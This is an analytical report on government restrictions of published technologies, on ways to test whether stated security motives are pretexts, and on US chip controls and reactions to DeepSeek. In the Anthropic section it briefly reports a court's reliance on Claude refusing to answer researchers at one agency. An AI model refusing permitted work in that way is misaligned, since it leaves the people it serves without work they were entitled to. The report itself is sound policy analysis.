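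American officials also came close to losing in court over electronic code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. The department said he needed one for the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit sided with him by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security and no court could review their decision. The court also noted that another academic said fear of the rules had led him to censor his own work.

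That ruling never became final. The court withdrew it so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government rewrote the rules before the panel met. A lower court eventually dismissed the suit after government lawyers promised not to enforce the remaining rules against work like Bernstein's.

### Why Washington gave way

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let people post free encryption source code online without a review if they emailed the government its web address. Posting the code did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, even though people there could download it. Years later, the bureau's successor, BIS, removed much published encryption software from its controls. BIS reasoned that any user can download such software without restriction once it is public, in a passage quoted by Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available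 Mass Market Encryption Software*.

By 1999 the government had several reasons to retreat:

- Online commerce needed strong encryption, and American companies feared losing customers to foreign rivals that already sold it.
- A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* also connects the change to lobbying by industry and privacy groups.
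- Programmers scattered around the world were writing free software together, so there was often no single manufacturer to license.
- European governments, alarmed by reports that American intelligence was intercepting commercial messages, wanted strong encryption for themselves.
- The Bernstein case might have ended in a Supreme Court defeat.

Easy copying was only one of the pressures to relax encryption controls, and PGP had been easy to copy since 1991. The new pressure seems to have been the growing cost of the controls to American business. The controls stayed relaxed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A senator called for new limits on encryption a few weeks later, but found no support and gave up.

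### Bird flu and the request to withhold details

The flu virus H5N1 kills many of the people it infects but rarely passes between them. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September. On 30 November an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journal Science to leave the methods and specific mutations out of Fouchier's paper, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. It wanted Nature to do the same with Kawaoka's paper.

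The board feared that someone could use the details to make a pandemic virus. It could not forbid publication, but the US government had funded the research and backed the request to omit them. Ingham and Hautefeuille (2011), in *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row*, report that the request was believed to be the first of its kind and that leading virologists warned of censorship. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

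This was the only one of the four disputes in which a government intervened before the full details were published. The intervention delayed publication by several months, but it still came late. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, an earlier expert panel had looked closely at laboratory safety, but the risk of deliberate misuse "didn't really surface". As with RSA, reviewers missed the danger when it would have been easiest to act.

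In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The board had seen clearer manuscripts and unpublished data, and NIH, which funded the work, stressed its practical uses, such as helping health officials look for the same mutations in wild viruses. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

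The Dutch government used a stronger tool, export control. It told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal, because doing so would export sensitive technology under European Union law. He threatened to go ahead without one, then applied under protest and received it within days, in April 2012. *Science* printed the paper that June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been entitled to demand the licence, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

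The American government shifted its focus from publication to research funding. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and the pause lasted until December 2017. The two papers were already public, but the pause could stop further experiments because virologists need money for laboratories and salaries.

### Printable guns

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a small Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could make largely on a 3D printer. Three days later the State Department demanded that he take them down, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. The department said that sharing the files might be an unlicensed export of technical data about weapons under the same arms export law that Meyer had cited in 1977.

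Wilson complied at once, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. Copies stayed on Mega, a file-hosting service based in New Zealand, and on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. "I mean, we win," Wilson told Popular Science (2013). Prindle found that soon afterwards more than 2,000 people were sharing the gun file on The Pirate Bay alone.

The US government nevertheless kept trying to restrict the files for years. Defense Distributed sued in 2015 but failed to win a preliminary injunction. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let it publish its gun files, but a group of states sued and blocked the settlement. The states feared guns that metal detectors would miss and police could not trace. In 2020 the government moved most such files to the Commerce Department's control, but posting ready-to-print gun files online still required a licence.

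The restriction may have kept the files off some large American websites, but it did not stop other designers from improving on them. In 2020 a man in Germany published plans for the FGC-9, a much more capable gun that rebels in Myanmar later built and used.

### Tornado Cash

Payments on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum are public, so anyone can follow money from one account to another. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, hides the trail. Users pay fixed sums into a common pool, and each keeps a secret code that they can later use to withdraw the same sum to a new account without revealing which deposit was theirs. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the network itself. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or switch off the main pools.

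In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying the service had laundered more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. That total seems to be close to everything the service had ever handled, including legitimate funds. The listing barred Americans from any dealings with the service and covered its web address and certain accounts (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2024). The following month the Treasury clarified that people could still copy and publish the code, as long as they did not use it for a banned transaction.

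Use of the service fell sharply, but the contracts kept running. The sanctions worked best on people who obey American law, and by 2024 North Korean hackers were again sending stolen money through the service.

Six users sued and, in November 2024, won on appeal. The law let the Treasury block foreign "property", and the judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could control them or stop others from using them. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that this reasoning may not protect services whose developers keep some control. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025. The lost appeal may not have been the only reason, since a new administration friendlier to the cryptocurrency industry had taken office.

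Governments could act against the developers more easily than against the software. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison in May 2024, Unlock Blockchain reports. In August 2025 a US jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges.

### What governments could still control

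| What someone published | First action | Could people still get it? | What became of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption, 1976 | 8 months later | Yes | No prosecution |
| PGP, 1991 | Within about 20 months | Yes | Case closed in 1996, rules relaxed in 2000 |
| H5N1 papers, 2012 | Before publication | Not in full for several months | Request withdrawn, licence granted |
| Liberator files, 2013 | 3 days later | Yes | Licence requirement survived |
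| Tornado Cash, 2019 | About 3 years later | Yes | Sanctions lifted in 2025 |

Acting quickly made little difference once the files were out. In the Liberator case, three days was already too late. Restrictions had more effect on things that people could not copy, such as research grants, commercial products and the authors' freedom. This pattern fits the enforcement explanation fairly well. Availability also did not guarantee widespread use. Anyone could get PGP in 1991, but most email stayed unencrypted for years.

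Governments backed down most over encryption, where a large domestic industry wanted them to, and least over guns, where no comparable industry depended on the files. There were only four disputes, so this could be a coincidence. The courts also mattered, but they matter much less in countries where judges can't overrule the government on such questions.

None of the four cases began with a rival state's success. American authorities acted mainly against their own residents or against software that belonged to no country, so hostility to the developer's country cannot explain these reactions. Hostility to possible users often can, as the NSA worried about foreign governments using the software and the Treasury worried about North Korea.

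### Publications that governments left alone

For each dispute there is a similar publication that the same governments tolerated or even paid for.

- **Encryption.** GnuPG, a free German program that does the same job as PGP, received money from Germany's economics ministry around 2000.
- **Viruses.** In 2005 Science and Nature published the genetic sequence and reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, after the same American advisory board had approved. In 2018 Canadian scientists published their method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail, and no government stopped them.
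- **Guns.** An American publisher openly sold Philip Luty's 1998 book on making a submachine gun from ordinary hardware-shop materials.
- **Hiding one's tracks.** The US Naval Research Laboratory developed the method behind Tor, free software that conceals who is visiting a website. Washington went on funding Tor while the police pursued criminals who used it. The Treasury did not sanction Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash.

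All of these could be copied about as easily as the publications that provoked a reaction, though readers of Luty's book needed some skill with metal. So ease of copying is not enough by itself. Governments seem to react only when they also fear a particular kind of user, such as a terrorist or a North Korean hacker, and when publicity makes the danger hard to ignore. Publicity may explain why governments reacted differently to Luty's book and the Liberator, since the book was the more useful guide to making a working gun.

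## How a government's stated reason is tested

Governments nearly always cite security when they restrict a foreign technology, but the companies and countries affected often suspect another motive. Courts and trade panels sometimes have to judge whether the official reason is credible, as do historians, who have more time and usually more documents.

### Why one measure can serve several motives

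Suppose a government bans foreign routers from its offices. If it fears spying, the ban removes equipment that it can't fully inspect. If it wants to help a domestic router maker, the ban gives that company guaranteed customers. If it cares about status, it may dislike having its ministries depend on a rival's product. The order would look the same in each case, and officials would probably cite security as the reason, because judges and trade rules allow security measures more readily than protection for domestic firms.

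Officials in the same government can also want different things. Suppose the router ban needs votes from three of five ministers. Two fear spying, one owes the domestic manufacturer a favour, and two oppose the ban. The ban passes, but it would have failed if either motive had been absent, so calling security or commerce "the" real reason would be misleading.

A stated reason is a pretext if it did not drive the decision. Mixed motives are more common and harder to judge. The most useful question is usually whether the government would have acted the same way without the motive it denies.

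### Six tests

1. Timing. A ban that follows a new intelligence finding looks more sincere than one that follows a lobbying campaign, and a justification that officials wrote after the decision looks worse still. But one event can trigger several motives. A product launch may reveal a danger and take customers from domestic firms on the same day.
2. Equal treatment of like cases. If two products carry the same risk and the government restricts only one, something besides that risk probably mattered. The difficulty is finding two products that really are alike. A Swedish and a Chinese company may sell similar equipment, but their governments have different powers over them and different intentions.
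3. Fit between the measure and the stated harm. A measure fits badly if it leaves the main source of harm untouched or restricts things that have nothing to do with it. Bad fit can also result from haste or incompetence. Good fit proves little, because a competent protectionist would design a measure that fits.
4. Internal documents. These show which arguments officials used with each other, as Kissinger's memorandum on Chile does. They are often the best evidence available, but officials write to persuade their colleagues and may keep embarrassing reasons off paper.
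5. What the government gives up when the measure becomes costly. A government that keeps a ban while its own exporters lose money probably believes in the danger, and one that trades the ban away for a better tariff deal probably believes in it less. However, a sensible government will also drop a sincere security measure if the cost exceeds the risk.
6. Who asked for the measure and who gains from it. Lobbying shows that a commercial motive was available, not that officials acted on it. Almost every restriction helps the product's competitors, and a competitor may be right about the danger. It is more informative when nobody at home gains, because that makes a commercial motive unlikely.

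### Russia's transit restrictions

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may break their trade commitments for security reasons. Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that no panel could review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also thought that countries should judge such matters for themselves.

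The panel disagreed in April 2019, in the first WTO ruling on the exception. It asked three questions:

- Was there a war or comparable emergency? The panel decides this for itself, on the facts.
- Did the country name its security interests in good faith? A country may choose its own interests, but it must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The less the situation resembles a war, the more it has to explain.
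- Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? It fails only if it is so remote from the emergency that the connection is implausible.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and restricting transit along the border had a plausible connection to it. But the first restrictions took effect on 1 January 2016, the day Ukraine and the European Union began to apply a trade agreement that Russia had opposed. Russia could have been responding to the conflict, punishing Ukraine for the agreement, or both. The panel did not have to decide which motive mattered more, because the plausibility test is lenient, excluding absurd excuses but allowing mixed motives.

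### The steel and aluminium tariffs

In March 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25% on imported steel and 10% on imported aluminium. The official reason was that imports were weakening industries the country would need in a war. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO, and in December 2022 its panels ruled against the United States in all four cases. The American government had pointed to excess production capacity around the world. The panels found that this was not an emergency in international relations, which must be comparable in gravity to a war.

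The United States therefore failed on the first question, and the panels never had to decide whether it had been sincere. Other evidence bears on its sincerity. Defense Secretary James Mattis agreed in a memorandum that unfairly traded imports harmed national security. But he wrote that the military needed only about 3% of American steel and aluminium production, that its supplies were not in danger, and that he worried about the effect on allies. Days before imposing the tariffs, Trump wrote that Canada and Mexico would escape them only if they signed a new North American trade agreement.

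Trade was evidently a large part of the motive, but that doesn't make the security reason a complete pretext. A president can bargain with a measure he also thinks is useful for defence, and Mattis partly accepted the security argument.

The American government rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body had no members because the American government had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never took effect.

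### Xiaomi

In January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term, the Pentagon listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing would have barred Americans from owning its shares. Xiaomi sued, and in March Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the measure.

The Pentagon had labelled Xiaomi a military company mainly because it was investing heavily in 5G and AI and because its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Contreras noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including people from an infant formula company. By the same reasoning, many ordinary businesses would have counted as military companies.

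He also considered timing. In 1998, Congress gave the Pentagon the power to make such a list, but the Pentagon didn't use it for about two decades and then listed dozens of companies within months. This made him doubt that important security interests were at stake. He didn't identify another motive, because he only had to decide whether the Pentagon had enough evidence. In May, under President Biden, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

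### TikTok

An April 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok, or lose access to American app stores. Congress had two reasons: China might collect data on 170 million American users, and it might secretly manipulate what they saw. The manipulation rationale was legally riskier because it concerned the content of speech.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 without dissent. It relied on the government's concern about data collection, and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. TikTok complained that Congress had singled it out, but the justices thought its size, the amount of sensitive data it collected and China's potential control over it justified different treatment. They also gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about what China might do.

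Trump suspended enforcement on his first day back in office, three days after the ruling, and extended the suspension several times that year. Congress had passed the law, so his delay is weak evidence of what the law's supporters had believed. Concluding that "the government" had never believed in the danger would treat Congress and the president as a single actor.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

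American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms for providing Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, or possibly use emergency powers to compel it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The Pentagon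 then designated the company under two separate laws, so there were two lawsuits.

Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that its security reason appeared to be a pretext. Her evidence covers most of the six tests:

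- Timing. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and had recorded no supply chain concern about it before 2026. An official wrote the memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth ordered it.
- Equal treatment. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
- Fit. The law that Lin was applying covers sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The company could not alter Claude or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to end all business with Anthropic.
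- Internal documents. The memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."
- Cost. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

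Some of this evidence has other explanations. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such objections, so their cases were not quite comparable. Agencies may have kept using Anthropic's models because they had no good substitute, even if they distrusted the company. OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic, so it stood to gain. But Lin's ruling cites no evidence that OpenAI asked for the designation.

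Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon's position, so the dates do not show which of the two led to the punishment that followed. Lin resolved this by applying a legal test that required the government to show that it *would* have taken the same steps without the criticism. Showing that it *could* have done so was not enough. She thought the government had failed this test, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble and the private negotiations had stayed respectful.

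On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. Anthropic's intentions therefore didn't matter. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

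But the two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority found that the refused contract term had prompted the exclusion and that Anthropic's public advocacy had played no part. The courts also read the same incidents differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on an objection that Anthropic had supposedly made to a military operation. In Lin's account, the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

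The standard of review explains part of the difference. The appeals court asked whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

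Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every supplier's models, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic, though the refused contract term might.

Commentators are also divided. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

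The measures may have had different motives. A refused contract term could by itself explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from military systems, but it is a poor explanation for the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The evidence that this order was meant to punish Anthropic seems strong.

Both rulings still stood in late November. Lin's permanent injunction blocked the wider measures, while the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own contracts (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*). Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive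 Panels Before*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change our minds. To compare two possible motives, A and B, we can write it in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

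Suppose we think a government is equally likely to have banned a foreign product for security reasons or commercial ones, so the odds are 1 to 1. Domestic firms then complain that the ban is costing them money, but the government keeps it. We judge the probability of this to be 0.6 if the motive was security and 0.3 if it was commercial. Dividing 0.6 by 0.3 gives 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of security, a probability of about 67%. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of security would move to 1 to 2, or about 33%.

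These probabilities are judgments, and people will disagree about them, but writing them down shows which evidence matters. The probability that officials say the ban protects national security might be 0.95 if that is true and 0.9 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.06, so the statement should hardly change anyone's mind.

The odds form assumes that exactly one of the two motives is the right explanation. If the government might have needed both, "both" has to be a third possibility. Suppose each possibility starts with a probability of one third, and the government's decision to keep the ban has a probability of 0.6 under security alone, 0.3 under commerce alone and 0.5 under both. The new probabilities are about 43%, 21% and 36%. Security alone is now the most likely explanation, but the probability that commerce played a part is still about 57%.

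### Why overlapping evidence must not count twice

We can multiply the odds by the full ratio of a second piece of evidence only if it is independent of the first once we assume a motive. Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 2, take even odds to 4 to 1. A newspaper article that only reports the first observation adds nothing.

This mistake would be easy to make in the Anthropic case. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies stopped using Claude or suspended access to it. They were all following that order, and the State Department's internal instructions gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS", meaning the president. Anyone who treated ten such decisions as independent judgments that Claude was dangerous, each with a ratio of 2, would reach odds of 1,024 to 1.

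The same caution applies to evidence of a wish to punish. Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance on 27 February, and Michael's memo complained about its conduct in the press three days later. Michael worked for Hegseth and knew what he had ordered, so the memo may partly echo his view. The memo's weight as evidence therefore depends on how likely it was under each motive, given that Hegseth had already posted his accusation. If the probability is 0.9 under a wish to punish and 0.75 under the other motive, the memo's likelihood ratio is only 1.2. With a ratio of 2 for Hegseth's post, the two documents together move even odds to 2.4 to 1. They would move them to 4 to 1 if the memo were independent and also had a ratio of 2.

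## Chip controls and the reaction to DeepSeek, 2022 to 2025

American chip controls on China began on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before DeepSeek existed, so they can't have started as a reaction to the Chinese open-weight models that later alarmed Washington. But they determined which chips DeepSeek could buy, and after it published R1, officials had to decide whether the controls had failed.

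### What the chip controls restricted

The American company Nvidia designed the best chips for training large models. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters now needed a licence to sell China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or components for supercomputers. They also needed one to supply equipment that China could use to make such chips. BIS would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories that made advanced chips, and would decide case by case for those owned by multinationals.

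The official reason for the controls was military. BIS said that China used these chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. Fear of a rival's power was also part of the public case from the start. A BIS official mentioned China's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

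The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise close to its best products. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test. The main measure became total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it also had high performance for its area. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains the area test as a way to tell newer, more efficient chips from older ones. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the change to cover the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed within the new limits.

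BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes other fixes made at the same time. Chinese companies could no longer buy restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and exporters needed licences to ship to more countries from which chips might be diverted to China. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and it added 140 entries to the Entity List, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

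These revisions mostly followed workarounds and smuggling rather than impressive Chinese models. That fits the enforcement explanation well, since BIS kept repairing a barrier it could still control. The spread hypothesis fits less well because the controls applied to any Chinese developer that wanted the chips, whether or not it planned to publish its models.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration announced a much broader system of controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited chip sales to most of the world. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely, while most other countries had a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres. A government could double its country's limit by signing a security agreement with Washington,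 according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Poland, Switzerland and Israel were not among the eighteen, so the United States was restricting supplies to friendly countries too, as it had in nuclear policy.

The rule also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, covering closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Sending such weights abroad would require a licence, which BIS would normally grant for companies from the eighteen allies and partners and refuse for others. The same requirement would apply to models trained abroad in data centres that used controlled chips. American and allied companies could still store their own weights in most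 countries if they met security conditions.

Open weights were exempt at any size. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that open models also raised the threshold for closed ones, because BIS would not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model. Suppose a company wanted to sell an Indian firm the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse it a licence. If a competitor then published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the company could sell its own weights without a licence, and anyone in China could download the competitor's.

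This comparison is close to the one needed to test the spread hypothesis, and the model that was easier to copy faced no restriction. The exemption could even have encouraged developers to release weights, since doing so removed the need for a licence.

However, the exemption is not a conclusive refutation. American export law already excluded most published technology, partly because of the encryption disputes, and a licence requirement for publishing weights might have lost in court under the First Amendment. The exemption also gave up little control at the time, because Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold. In 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but had kept the option for later. Officials might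 have reacted differently to a published model that they thought was dangerous.

The rule's drafters feared copying and acted against the kind they thought they could prevent, setting security standards to stop foreign powers from stealing closed weights. Gomes complains that they set out to control weights and then exempted most of them. The exemption looks inconsistent with keeping AI from adversaries, but it makes more sense if the drafters thought restricting published files would be unlawful or useless.

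The rule never took full effect. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries placed in a second tier. BIS did not object to the exemption for open weights. The same day, it warned companies about letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips.

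### What DeepSeek published, and what it cost

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The company published:

- the weights of the full model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text;
- six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama and trained on R1's outputs;
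- a paper on the training method, which rewarded the model for reaching correct answers;
- a licence that let anyone use, sell and distil the model.

DeepSeek did not publish the training data or the complete training code. The full model needed expensive hardware, but some of the smaller models ran on a laptop.

A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, about $600 billion, largely because investors had heard that DeepSeek trained the model for $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on an earlier model, V3. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and its researchers reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this cost about $294,000. The final runs for both models therefore cost a little under $6 million together.

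But the final training run is only part of a model's cost. Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, points out that the $6 million left out salaries, earlier research and the data centres, which DeepSeek owned. He cites a specialist firm's estimate that the company's equipment would have required $1.6 billion of investment, and calls that more plausible. The two numbers measure different things, because a company can use a billion dollars' worth of chips for many projects, one of which costs $6 million. Pajot also blames DeepSeek's aggressive publicity, but its V3 report had said plainly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Much of the confusion came from people who compared one Chinese training run with an American company's whole budget.

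It is also unclear whether R1 showed that the chip controls had failed. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 revision. If so, R1 mainly exposed the weakness of the first rule. If DeepSeek also had restricted H100 chips, as some analysts claimed, smuggling was a bigger problem than officials had thought. Pajot thinks either possibility casts doubt on the controls, but adds that they may still have kept R1 from being better. This can't be checked, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

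OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. The *Nature* paper denied deliberate distillation but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could have indirectly passed on some of those models' abilities.

Pajot argues that Washington's real worry was DeepSeek's nationality. As evidence, he notes that few people noticed when American researchers built an open reasoning model for under $50 soon afterwards. But the two achievements differ too much for a useful comparison. The researchers trained an existing Alibaba model a little further on a thousand worked answers from a Google model, and the $50 didn't cover the development of either model. The low cost still showed how quickly others could imitate part of what R1 did once capable models were available.

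### How governments reacted

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within a month of R1's release. The table lists the main measures of 2025 and where each falls on the response scale.

| Date | Government | What it did | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Told personnel not to use DeepSeek | 2 |
| 30 January | Italy | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | 3 |
| 31 January | Texas | Banned the app on state government devices | 2 |
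| 31 January | NASA | Blocked DeepSeek on its devices and networks | 2 |
| 3 February | Taiwan | Banned DeepSeek throughout the public sector | 2 |
| 4 February | Australia | Ordered DeepSeek products off federal government systems and devices | 2 |
| 10–11 February | New York and Virginia | Banned the app on state government devices | 2 |
| 15 February | South Korea | Got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app, until 28 April | 3 |
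| 27 June | Germany | Berlin's data regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Request for 3 |
| December | US Congress | Ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems | 2 |

Italy moved fastest against private use. Its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority found the reply wholly inadequate. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, abroad without their consent, some of it to a company affiliated with ByteDance. The app returned there after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. In Germany, Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, asked the company to meet European rules on sending data to China or withdraw the app. When it did neither,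 she used a European procedure under which the app stores first decide whether to remove the app.

These actions look reasonably sincere by the tests that courts apply. They fitted the stated harm, and South Korea let the app back after DeepSeek made changes. Italy had also treated an American company much the same way when it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data in spring 2023, so hostility to China is a weak explanation for the Italian order.

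Concern about Chinese-owned apps explains the bans on government use better than DeepSeek's success in AI does. Taiwan and Australia cited national security, and Texas banned DeepSeek in the same announcement as RedNote, a Chinese social media app. RedNote had published no powerful AI model, but like DeepSeek, it had a Chinese owner and many American users.

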